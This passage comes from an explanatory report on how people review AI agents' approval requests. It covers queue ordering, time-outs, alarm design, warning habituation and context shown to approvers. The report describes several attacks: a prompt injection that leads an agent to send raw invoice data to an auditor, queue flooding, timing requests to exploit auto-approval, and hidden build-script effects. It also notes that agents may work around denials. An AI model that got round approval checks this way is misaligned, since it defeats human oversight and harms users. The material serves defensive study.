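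Users often know about deadlines that software can't detect, such as a flight at six. But each user gains by marking a request as urgent, and in a shared queue that delays other people's requests.

A rule treats all users alike and is easy to inspect. It might, for example, class a request as urgent if it would repair a service that monitoring shows to be down. But that rule would not class the flight as urgent, and it would class a checkout restart as urgent even at four in the morning, when nobody is shopping. A classifier could take such circumstances into account, but as in the clinic, it might also put far more requests in the top class than the approver can handle.

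Combining these options seems most sensible. The agent or user could supply facts that software can check, such as what has stopped working and when the deadline is, and a rule could use these to assign an urgency class. Limiting how many urgent requests each user may have waiting would discourage users from exaggerating urgency. Nobody appears to have compared these options on requests from agents, so this recommendation is a judgement.

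### Weighing delay against review time

Two classes are a crude way to represent delay costs that range from a few cents to hundreds of dollars a minute. If the company can estimate the cost for each request, Odoni gives the ordering that minimises the total:

rank = delay cost per minute / expected review time

The approver first reviews the request with the highest rank, which is the cost of each minute of delay divided by the review time in minutes. Suppose two requests are waiting. Delaying a database change costs $6 a minute and reviewing it takes 6 minutes, so its rank is 1. Delaying a refund costs $2 a minute and reviewing it takes 1 minute, so its rank is 2 and the approver reviews it first.

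If the refund goes first, it is finished after 1 minute and the database change after 7, so the total cost is (1 × $2) + (7 × $6) = $44. In the opposite order, the cost is (6 × $6) + (7 × $2) = $50. The database change is three times as urgent, but it should go second because it would delay the refund by six minutes, while the refund delays it by only one.

This rule moves complicated requests back in the queue. If refunds kept arriving, they would keep going ahead of the database change, even though a complicated action is often one where the approver might find a problem. The formula also doesn't include severity.

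The rule also moves skimmed requests up the queue if the software estimates review times from past behaviour. Once approvers start skimming database changes in 2 minutes instead of reading them properly in 6, the estimate falls, the rank of these changes rises to 3, and they go ahead of refunds. The company could avoid this by basing the expected time for each kind of request on how long a careful review takes.

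The formula assumes that each minute of delay does the same harm, which is often untrue. Delaying an order cancellation does no harm until the parcel leaves, after which the approval is worthless. Such a request needs a deadline as well as an estimate of harm per minute.

### What tests of queue order have found

No one appears to have published a test of how ordering by urgency affects approval requests from AI agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) comes closest, but it studies clarifying questions instead of approvals. In its model, several agents share one person, and each lacks a fact it needs for its task, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. An agent can ask the person or search old records for the answer.

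In a simulation of 864 groups of three or four tasks with different delay costs, two of the strategies tested never searched and differed only in the order of the questions. Asking first about the most urgent task, the one with the highest delay cost, led to total costs that were on average 30.9% above the best possible. Asking in random order led to costs 58.8% above it.

The simulated person always answers correctly and takes the same time over each question, so the model can't show whether people read urgent requests less carefully. Wang and colleagues also ran a case study in which language models carried out purchasing tasks, but they gave every task the same delay cost, so no task was more urgent than another.

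They also proved that no score based on one task alone always gives the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. With only these two waiting, the person should answer A first. Adding task C, which only the person can resolve, changes the best choice to B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave the person free for C.

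Approvals are usually simpler, because an agent can't find permission in old records. If every agent stops work until the person answers, and all answers take equally long, Wang and colleagues show that it is optimal to answer requests in order of how much harm their delay does, starting with the most harmful. The more complicated result matters when an agent can get by without the approval, for example by archiving a file instead of deleting it. Its request can then go lower in the queue, as long as the agent can withdraw it.

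A delayed approval matters little while the agent has other work to do. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives an estimated waiting time and can continue with other tasks while the request is held. The delay matters more once those tasks run out, so the queue should take account of how much other work the agent has.

The nearest evidence from real people comes from operators who supervised several robots. Chien, Lewis and Mehrotra (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, compared three ways of handling the robots' requests. Operators either saw all the requests and chose among them, received them in order of arrival, or received the shortest job first. Shortest first was statistically tied with the best arrangement on every measure except the number of victims missed, where arrival order did best and free choice did worst. Arrival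 order came last on at least one other measure.

These results don't clearly favour one order. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible Guidance*, which reanalyses data from experiments of this kind, reports that operators did worse than predicted when the system chose the next robot, and argues that people have difficulty following such guidance. A theoretically optimal order may lose part of its advantage if the approver has to keep switching between unfamiliar tasks. However, none of these experiments ranked requests by how much harm a delay would do, and helping a robot is only loosely comparable to approving an action.

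### Old requests, similar requests and a full queue

If urgent requests keep arriving, a routine one may wait for hours. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a request's priority as it waits. For example, the software could aim to have urgent requests reviewed within 5 minutes and all others within an hour, and always show the request that is due first. A routine request from 10:00 would then go ahead of an urgent one from 10:56, because the routine one is due at 11:00 and the urgent one at 11:01.

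Ageing ensures that old requests get reviewed, but it doesn't add reviewing time. In an overloaded queue, nearly every request eventually passes its target, so urgent requests wait behind old ones. An old request also isn't necessarily important. For example, once an order has shipped, the software should remove a request to cancel it instead of moving that request to the top.

Grouping similar requests can save time without making approvers read less carefully. An approver who handles twelve refunds in a row has to look up the refund policy only once. If this cut the average review from 75 to 60 seconds, the average wait would fall to 2 minutes, the same as with skimming, but the approver would still read every request. It is better to group requests that are already waiting, because holding the first refund until eleven more arrive would cancel out some of the benefit.

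The approver should be able to deny one refund and approve the rest. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that people who face too many requests may learn to click "Approve All". They could then approve a refund to the wrong account without looking at it.

When the queue is full, the company can stop agents from adding to it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a theoretical case for such limits in fields like patent examination, where submissions can grow faster than the number of reviewers. Naito requires that the number of submissions times the review time for each not exceed the time reviewers have. At 60 requests an hour, the example company's approver would need 75 minutes of review time every hour, and would either leave some requests unread or read each less thoroughly.

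If at most eight requests may wait, the last to join has seven ahead of it and one under review, so it waits about 8 × 75 seconds, or 10 minutes. When the queue is full, other agents must pause before sending their requests. Their tasks are still late, but the approver's list stops growing at eight. The limit should leave room for urgent requests, or eight requests to rename folders could block one from an agent with a failed checkout.

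Making agents stop while they wait already sets a mild limit of this kind, since a stopped agent can't send another request. The earlier calculations ignore this. If each of the 40 agents sends one request per hour of working time and does nothing until the answer arrives, the average wait is about 3.2 minutes instead of 6.25. Letting agents continue with other tasks gets more work done but removes this limit.

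A company can instead send fewer requests to people when staff are short. According to Wang and colleagues, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate to a person. This would be risky for approvals, because whether a person reviewed a dangerous action could then depend on how many staff were available. A later section covers limits on each approver's workload.

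### When nobody answers in time

A time-out sets how long a request may wait. In the example, where the approver takes requests in order of arrival, the share waiting longer than *t* hours is:

*ρ* × e^(−(*μ* − *λ*) × *t*)

When 40 requests arrive an hour, about 22% wait more than 10 minutes, and at 46 an hour the share rises to about 69%. If the software approved requests after 10 minutes, about 9 actions an hour would go ahead unread at the lower rate and about 32 at the higher rate.

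These figures assume that expired requests stay in the queue, so the approver still reads them after the action has run. If the software removes them, the requests behind them move up and fewer expire, about 4.5% at 40 requests an hour and 8.4% at 46. But the queue would then be shorter partly because some requests were approved unread, and waiting times alone would not show this.

Averages also understate the danger if an attacker chooses when to submit a request. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attacker who submits a risky request on a Friday, knowing that it will be approved automatically after two hours and that nobody will look at it before Monday. An attacker could also flood the queue. At 96 requests an hour, an approver who can read 48 would leave at least half unread. These scenarios come from a list of threats that the researchers drew up with the help of generative AI, not from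 reported attacks. The researchers recommend setting time-outs according to risk, refusing requests by default, and escalating requests that time out instead of approving them automatically.

Refusal is the safest default for an action that would do grave harm, but it can also do harm. If nobody answers the request to restart the checkout, refusing it keeps the shop closed. The agent may also send the same request again, which adds to the queue that caused the time-out. For urgent requests, it is therefore better to alert a second approver well before the time limit.

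Holding the request indefinitely suits a severe action that isn't urgent, such as deleting the old files, though the task may never finish. LangChain's advice to check again after a long pause also applies here. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, takes a held action that a person has approved and evaluates it again under the current rules and circumstances before deciding whether to release it.

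Automatic approval on time-out is the hardest to justify. If an action is safe enough to run without review after ten minutes, an allow rule could usually let it run immediately and save the approver a request. The exception is an action that somebody might reasonably want to veto, such as a routine newsletter that goes out at five unless an editor objects. This works only if an editor is there to see the request before it times out.

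Most current products seem to hold an action until someone answers. Joshi reports that four of five unnamed agent programs tested wait indefinitely for an answer. LangChain's pause does the same by default. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for companies' agent systems, lets each organisation choose whether a time-out ends the action or holds it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) lets organisations configure automatic approval, but does not tie it to a time-out.

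Joshi argues that software should never answer for the person while it is running, and suggests sending a reminder after a delay instead. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI advises the opposite, treating a time-out as a refusal. The disagreement is partly about whether anybody is there to answer. A programmer at lunch can answer a held request after coming back, but there may be nobody watching a scheduled overnight task. For unattended work, Joshi wants the software to immediately refuse anything that would need a person's approval.

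In either case, the agent needs an accurate account of what happened. Joshi describes programs that shut down with a request still open and record a "cancel", which is then read as the user's refusal. Joshi also warns that a bare "denied" can lead an agent to retry or look for a way around the refusal. After a time-out, the message should state that the action did not run and that nobody answered, so that the agent doesn't mistake the time-out for a decision.

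## Making urgent requests visible

Moving a request to the top of the queue does little good if the approver doesn't notice how it differs from the previous one. Nguyen and colleagues describe interfaces where every tool call produces a similarly prominent approval card, and dashboards that show reading a file as prominently as running a system command. In a workflow with five agents, one operation can produce five such cards in a row. These scenarios, like the others they describe, are possible failures rather than reported cases.

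In the example company, a request to rename a folder and a request to restore the shop's database from last night's backup might appear on identical white cards with green buttons, so the approver would have to read both to tell them apart.

### Ways of drawing attention

A designer can make a request stand out in several ways:

- Position: a fixed area at the top of the screen keeps urgent requests in view even while the approver scrolls through the others.
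- Colour and size: one red card among forty grey ones is easy to spot wherever it is. If fifteen are red, the approver has to read them to find the worst. A word or symbol should repeat what the colour means, because some approvers are colour-blind.
- Sound: a tone reaches an approver who is looking elsewhere, but it also distracts one who is reading another request.
- Interruption: a window that covers the screen is hard to miss, but it makes the approver break off the current review.
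- Effort to dismiss: the software can require more than one click before it accepts an approval.

Urgency and severity need different cues. A sound is appropriate for the request to restart the failed checkout. The request to delete the old files can wait silently, but its approval button should be harder to press. The request to restore the database needs both the sound and the harder button.

The effort needed to dismiss a prompt matters most when an approver has got used to pressing the same key each time. Nguyen and colleagues warn that malicious software could insert a request at that moment, and they recommend a confirmation step that a single keypress can't complete.

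### What control rooms learned about alarms

Refineries and power stations have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Their operators watch for alarms, which usually combine a sound, a flashing light and a message. Two widely used documents on alarm design are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. ISA-18.2 sets requirements, and separate technical reports advise on how to meet them (Alford, 2019).

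ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to carry it out.

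Every approval request needs a response, but many don't need a timely one. By this definition, the checkout restart should raise an alarm and the folder request shouldn't. The defined response has to be more than "approve". For the restart, it could be to check that monitoring shows the checkout down, then approve the restart or call the engineer on duty. The condition about time also shows when a brighter card won't help. If an action becomes pointless after two minutes and the approver is usually in the middle of a longer review, the company needs a rule or a second approver.

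Alarm designers also limit how many alarms may claim the highest priority. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) summarises the EEMUA recommendations and compares them with figures from industry. Applied to the example company's 40 requests an hour, the shares work out as follows:

| Priority | Recommended share | Requests an hour | Share found in industry | Requests an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
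| Low | 80% | 32 | 25% | 10 |
| Medium | 15% | 6 | 40% | 16 |
| High | 5% | 2 | 35% | 14 |

The approver would see a high-priority card about every half hour with the recommended shares, but about every four minutes, or 112 times in an eight-hour shift, with the industry shares. At that rate, the colour would no longer indicate that a request was unusual.

The industry figures are rough. The Energy Institute credits them to Matrikon, a supplier of alarm software, and gives the same three percentages for oil and gas, petrochemicals, power and all other industries. Hills's dissertation on company alarm data found a similar tendency, with the high-priority share averaging five to six times the standard's limit. If that limit is 5%, the same share would give the approver 10 to 12 high-priority requests an hour.

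### How many alarms one person can handle

EEMUA recommends an average of one alarm every ten minutes and a peak of no more than ten in that time. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives one or two as a typical target and tells companies to act if the average exceeds three. The example company's approver receives 6.7 requests every ten minutes, more than twice Emerson's limit for action.

The peaks are also too high. The Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than an operator can manage effectively, for example more than ten in ten minutes. If the company's requests arrive at random, about 7.7% of ten-minute periods will contain more than ten. Emerson recommends keeping that share below 1% and acting when it passes 5%.

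These limits don't transfer directly to approval queues. A control-room operator also has a plant to run, and an alarm may start a long investigation, so an approver whose only job is to review requests can probably handle more of them. The limits fit better when an engineer answers agents' requests while doing other work, because each request interrupts that work.

A company can often reduce the number of approval requests by finding the few sources that produce most of them. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The operating company removed 25% of the alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26%. For approvals, a company could count requests by tool and rule, since one badly written rule may be sending the same harmless command to the approver all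 day.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged a cracking plant at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Operators faced what HSE calls a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion.

HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000) reports that in the last 11 minutes of that period, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's investigation also found that 87% of the 2,040 alarms in the system had high priority, although many only gave information. An operator who followed the priorities would have had to treat almost every alarm as an emergency.

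Better priorities alone might not have prevented the explosion. HSE also blames poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control-room screens gave no overview of the process, so operators saw hundreds of separate symptoms without seeing the fault behind them.

An approval queue could produce the same effect. If the shop's database fails, twenty agents may each ask to restart something, and twenty flashing cards would make the failure harder to understand. Grouping the requests under one heading, "shop database down", would direct the approver to the common cause.

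### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value, which created an order worth $444 billion. Two British regulators later fined the business a total of £61.6 million for failures in its controls.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs what the trader saw. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

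A window then opened with 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screenfuls. The trader had two choices below the list, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The software did not require the trader to scroll through the warnings, and the trader chose the override without doing so.

The order of the list made matters worse. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the window mixed 65 hard blocks, which a trader can't override, with 646 soft warnings. The warning about the size of the whole order was at the bottom. Even a trader who reached it would have learned little, because without the data feed, the warning showed only that the software could not find the total.

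The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final window then showed the remaining 291 orders and their total value, about $196 billion, or nearly 3,400 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked "OK". The total wasn't buried in a long list this time, so poor visibility can't fully explain the second mistake. The trader had already seen the expected figure and may have treated the final window as a formality.

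The trader noticed the error at 09:07 while looking at a different system and cancelled the order about three minutes later. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Separate monitoring had produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the team covering for absent colleagues did not escalate them.

The FCA concludes that a hard block on the total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The London desk added one at $4 billion eleven days after the error. Some limits on agent actions should therefore be rules that forbid the action outright. If no refund at the example company should exceed $10,000, the software can refuse a $10 million refund without relying on a tired approver to notice the amount.

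An earlier incident at the same business shows how an unranked list can lead to financial losses. In May 2018, a desk had to buy and sell 3.5 million shares at the same closing price. The stock exchange rejected both orders as too large. According to the PRA, the monitoring software neither linked the two rejections nor ranked alerts by size or deadline, so staff worked through them in sequence. They saw the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but didn't see the rejected sale until the market had closed. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

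### Why warnings fade

An alert that stands out at first may not stand out a few days later, because people pay less attention to a signal they see repeatedly. This is called habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured it in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* by showing people computer security warnings inside a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply by the second time a person saw the same warning, and fell further with more repetitions. The example company's approver sees 320 cards in an eight-hour shift.

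The researchers also tested a polymorphic warning, which looks different each time it appears. Attention to it declined much less, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements. But these measures show how people process a warning, not whether they make a better decision.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They recorded brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week, and found that attention fell with repeated exposure but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower with changing warnings. The benefit lasted at least three weeks, which is short compared with how long an approver might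 do the job.

Changing the appearance of approval cards has a drawback that these experiments didn't measure. If red means severe, the software can't also use red for variety. Designers would have to vary something that carries no meaning, such as the border or layout, and changing the layout could slow down an approver who knows where to find the details.

### Making people look at one field

Software can direct attention to the important part of a warning without changing the whole warning. Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues (2013) tested features that do this in *Your Attention Please*. In two of their experiments, a website showed participants what looked like a request from their operating system to install software, with clues that the software might be harmful. Some designs only highlighted the important text, while others also briefly delayed the option to install. People who saw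 the designs with a delay were significantly less likely to ignore the clues than people who saw an ordinary window.

In a third experiment, participants answered the same window many times while one field contained nothing useful. The researchers then put critical information in that field. Participants were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision with the designs that kept people from answering immediately as with the ordinary window.

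Everyone in that experiment had already seen many repetitions, so it couldn't show how much repetition had reduced attention. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups with fewer repetitions. With the ordinary window, the share of people who responded to the changed text fell to about a third after more repetition. Some of the special designs also became less effective, but the three that made people interact with the text, for example by moving the mouse across it or typing it out, did not. Those three also had the highest response rates.

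For a refund, this suggests making the approver type the amount or the last digits of the account before the software enables the approve button. Under the earlier assumptions, if this step takes five seconds and applies to all 40 requests an hour, the average review rises from 75 to 80 seconds and the average wait from 6.25 to 10.7 minutes. If it applies only to the two high-priority requests, the average wait would rise to about 6.4 minutes. The experiments were short, and after several months an approver might copy the digits as automatically as others click.

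### Browser warnings used by millions of people

People heed some warnings even when they can override them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown during everyday use of Chrome and Firefox. When a browser couldn't verify a website's identity, Chrome users continued past the warning 70.2% of the time and Firefox users 33.0%. For warnings about malicious software, the figures were 23.2% in Chrome and 7.2% in Firefox.

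Design could explain part of the difference in how often users continued past identity warnings, because continuing took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. But Firefox could also store a user's decision about a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on later visits. Chrome's users therefore saw more warnings about sites they had already decided to trust, which could make them continue more often even if they paid just as much attention. The two browsers also had different users.

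*Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Reeder et al., 2014) reports an experiment that showed Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning to separate these explanations. Fewer people continued past the copy than past Chrome's usual warning, but it closed only part of the gap between the browsers. The rest must have had other causes, such as repeated warnings or differences between the users.

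### Noticing and understanding

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) then designed a new identity warning for Chrome, described in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to choose safety anyway. The new design made the safe choice a bright button and the option to continue much less conspicuous. The share of people who made the safe choice rose by almost 30 percentage points, but the researchers concluded that people still did not understand the warning well.

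That result is good enough for a browser, because leaving a suspicious website is nearly always safe and the user needn't know why. Neither choice is as safe for an approver. If a brighter button leads the approver to decide on the database restore without understanding it, denying it may keep the shop closed for no reason, and approving it may erase last night's orders. A conspicuous card can help the approver notice the request sooner and focus on the right field, but judging the restore still requires knowing what the backup contains and what has happened since.

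Nobody appears to have published a test of these display methods on requests from AI agents. Yan's experiment varied which actions people had to decide on, not how the prompts looked. The findings on habituation seem most likely to apply to agent requests, since an approval card is also a window that people see often and usually accept. EEMUA's limit of one alarm every ten minutes is a much weaker guide, because running a refinery is a different job from reviewing requests such as refunds.

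## What an approver needs to know before deciding

In many systems, the request to restore the shop's database would consist of a single command:

`pg_restore --clean --dbname=shop /backups/nightly.dump`

This loads a backup file into a database called "shop", and the "--clean" option deletes the existing tables first. An approver who knows the tool can work that out. But the command doesn't show how old the backup is, how many orders have come in since, or what the user asked the agent to do. Here is the same request with full decision context, using invented details:

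| Question | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| What exactly will run? | The command above, unchanged since the agent proposed it at 14:12 |
| On what, and for whom? | The shop's live database, for the engineer on duty, who started this task |
| What did the user ask for? | "Get the checkout working again. Don't lose any orders." |
| Which earlier steps led here? | 14:06: the agent found a damaged table of discounts. 14:08: it restarted the checkout, which failed again. |
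| What will change? | All 64 tables return to their state at 02:00. The 1,312 orders placed since then disappear. |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only if somebody copies the current database first, which takes about 4 minutes |
| What happens after a denial? | The checkout stays down. The agent can propose restoring the discount table alone. |

The approver can now see that the restore would delete 1,312 orders although the user said not to lose any. It takes a few seconds to deny the request and tell the agent to restore only the discount table.

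Software can fill in most of these rows without the agent's help. The gate already holds the command, the user's words are in the conversation, and a log of tool calls contains the earlier steps. The row on changes takes more work, because the software has to look up the backup's date and count the newer orders.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer whether an action can be undone, and that they distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The agent in the example has permission to run pg_restore, but that doesn't mean the user would accept losing a morning's orders.

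The last row gives the approver an alternative to suggest. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 4 of the 12 participants wanted to be able to offer an alternative when the agent stopped for approval, rather than only accept or reject its suggestion.

A request to rename a folder doesn't need all seven rows. Longer reviews delay other requests in the queue, so it makes sense to keep the full set for severe actions.

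### An allowed step in a forbidden task

The restore is harmful whatever the agent did beforehand, but other requests become harmful only because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only".

During the task, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection, and it copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. An approver who checks only these three things will approve the request, and the auditor will receive the raw invoice rows, which the user wanted to withhold.

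The researchers call this a cumulative violation, because it can be recognised only by relating the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as sending the file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Highlighting the recipient's name therefore helps with local violations but not cumulative ones.

Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles:

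- Restate the user's intent: the screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
- Bind the approval to the exact action: the screen shows the tool, file and recipient that the software recorded instead of the agent's paraphrase. The software checks again if any of them change after the review.
- Compose the consequence: one statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter.
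- Keep every claim checkable: the statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence.

In the invoice example, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would now send it to the approved auditor. It doesn't call this a violation. The approver compares the statement with "summary totals only" and decides.

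To produce the statement, a recorder logs the calls that the agent actually makes, and a tracker follows where the contents of each file came from. When the agent writes a file *z* after reading inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the tracker applies this rule:

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

*L*(*z*) is the set of sources that may have contributed to the file. The rule includes the sources of every input, even if the agent read an input without copying anything from it. The set can therefore list too many sources, but it never leaves out a sensitive one.

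In the invoice example, the software can't classify the request from the file's sources alone, because a proper file of totals also comes from the raw rows. It has to consider how the agent derived the file as well. It then classifies the request as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the record is incomplete.

### What 80 reviewers decided

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and each reviewed 12 requests. The requests came from email, document and purchasing tasks of up to 12 steps, and half of the requests were malicious.

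Twenty people used each of four interfaces. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact inputs of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of all earlier events. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

| | Conventional prompt | Exact inputs | Full log | Ledger |
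|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Reported workload (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points from the conventional prompt to the log, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger. The first drop has a rough 95% interval of 10 to 35 points. That calculation treats all decisions as independent, but each person made 12, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

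The gain from the ledger over the log is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the researchers estimated 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so organising the facts may have made no difference. With only 20 people per interface, a few unusually careful reviewers in one group could produce such a gap. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

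The ledger saved about 5 seconds on a typical decision compared with the log, though the interval only just excludes zero. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each format. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of files, and that these cases may need a diagram or a step-by-step account.

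More context also made reviewers refuse more legitimate requests. This matters at the example company, where only 2 of the 40 requests an hour deserve denial. If the study's rates applied there, an approver with the conventional prompt would let through 1.1 bad requests an hour and refuse 3.2 good ones. With the ledger, the approver would let through 0.5 and refuse 5.4, which means refusing between three and four more good requests for each additional bad one stopped.

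But those rates probably wouldn't carry over to the company's approver, who might see nineteen good requests for each bad one. People who find something wrong with every second request have a strong reason to keep looking. The volunteers also made just 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, with no queue of other agents waiting. The study shows what people can do with the information when they have time to read it, which is probably close to the best case.

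### Whether software can find the consequence

Hossain and colleagues assumed in their user study that the ledger's statements were correct. In real use, software has to work out each consequence, and an approver may never learn about one it misses.

The researchers tested their software on 120 requests that violated the user's instructions and 120 that didn't. It flagged 107 of the violations (38 of 40 local ones and 69 of 80 cumulative ones), missed 7 and classed 6 as unknown. Of the other 120 requests, it wrongly flagged 5 and classed 2 as unknown.

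They then removed parts of the software to see which ones mattered. Without its record of earlier steps, it found only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. Without the comparison with the user's instructions, it found 30, and false alarms on harmless requests rose from 5 to 15. So a general warning that an action is "sensitive" is a poor substitute for showing the approver what the user asked for.

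The software can also block actions itself. It was tested on two agents based on small language models, each with 120 malicious runs and 120 harmless ones. When every request went through, the agents caused unauthorised effects in 52 and 58 of their malicious runs. When the software blocked violations and unknowns, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, a drop of about 88% without any human review. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless runs.

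Reviewers who used the ledger denied about 76% of unsafe requests. The two tests used different cases, so we can't conclude from these figures that the software judges better than people. But the figures support Hossain and colleagues' proposal to leave clear violations to software and send people the unknown cases, along with an account of what evidence is missing.

The software needs a complete record of events. When the researchers hid some events from it, it found only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. It also classed more requests as unknown and blocked them, so the agents completed only 76.7% of their harmless runs. An incomplete record could also produce a confident but wrong summary. Nobody knows how often approvers would notice the error, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study that deliberately shows people wrong summaries.

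### Short commands with hidden effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents that misused files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness that hadn't yet caused demonstrated harm.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. Some cases had both causes.

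One such command was `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code setup.py contains. The prompt looks the same whether that code installs a library or deletes the user's documents. Another was `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program and also runs scripts from outside libraries that the program uses. Zhong and colleagues describe a malicious library whose script reads the user's SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, and changes the user's command-line settings, while the approver sees only `cargo build`.

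The effect of a short command can be unclear because the command names a program without showing the files and settings the program will use. Even an expert in pg_restore can't tell from the command how old nightly.dump is.

Long commands can be just as hard to judge. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, the approval prompt showed a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it for both words. One line would have been enough to explain that the edit changes "hello" to "replaced" in the file foo. The user could also choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can edit.

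These counts don't show how common such problems are, because people rarely report prompts that worked. An agent also labelled the causes of most reports, and the researchers reviewed its labels. In the 80 cases with automatic approval, a better prompt wouldn't have helped unless the user had turned prompts back on. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to turn prompts off. This is plausible, but incident reports can't establish it.

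Their alternative is a filesystem, YoloFS, that lets the command run but stores the agent's changes separately from the real files. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, modified, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS blocks the read beforehand and asks the user about the file by name. During the `cargo build`, the user would see a request to read the SSH key, which is much easier to judge than a request to build a program.

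In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of their own commands reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in a separate copy of the disk until the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. These results don't measure how well people judge a list of effects. The method works only for files. An email or a payment can't be held this way, so the approver needs an accurate preview of what will be sent and to whom.

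### Three people approve a $900 million mistake

A payment screen can hide the effect of an action as thoroughly as a command can. In August 2020, Citibank was managing a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In Re* (2022) describes what went wrong, relying largely on the trial judge's findings.

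Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest due up to that day. In Citibank's payment software, Flexcube, the easiest way to do this was to enter a repayment of the entire loan. Staff then had to redirect the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account", so that only the interest would leave the bank.

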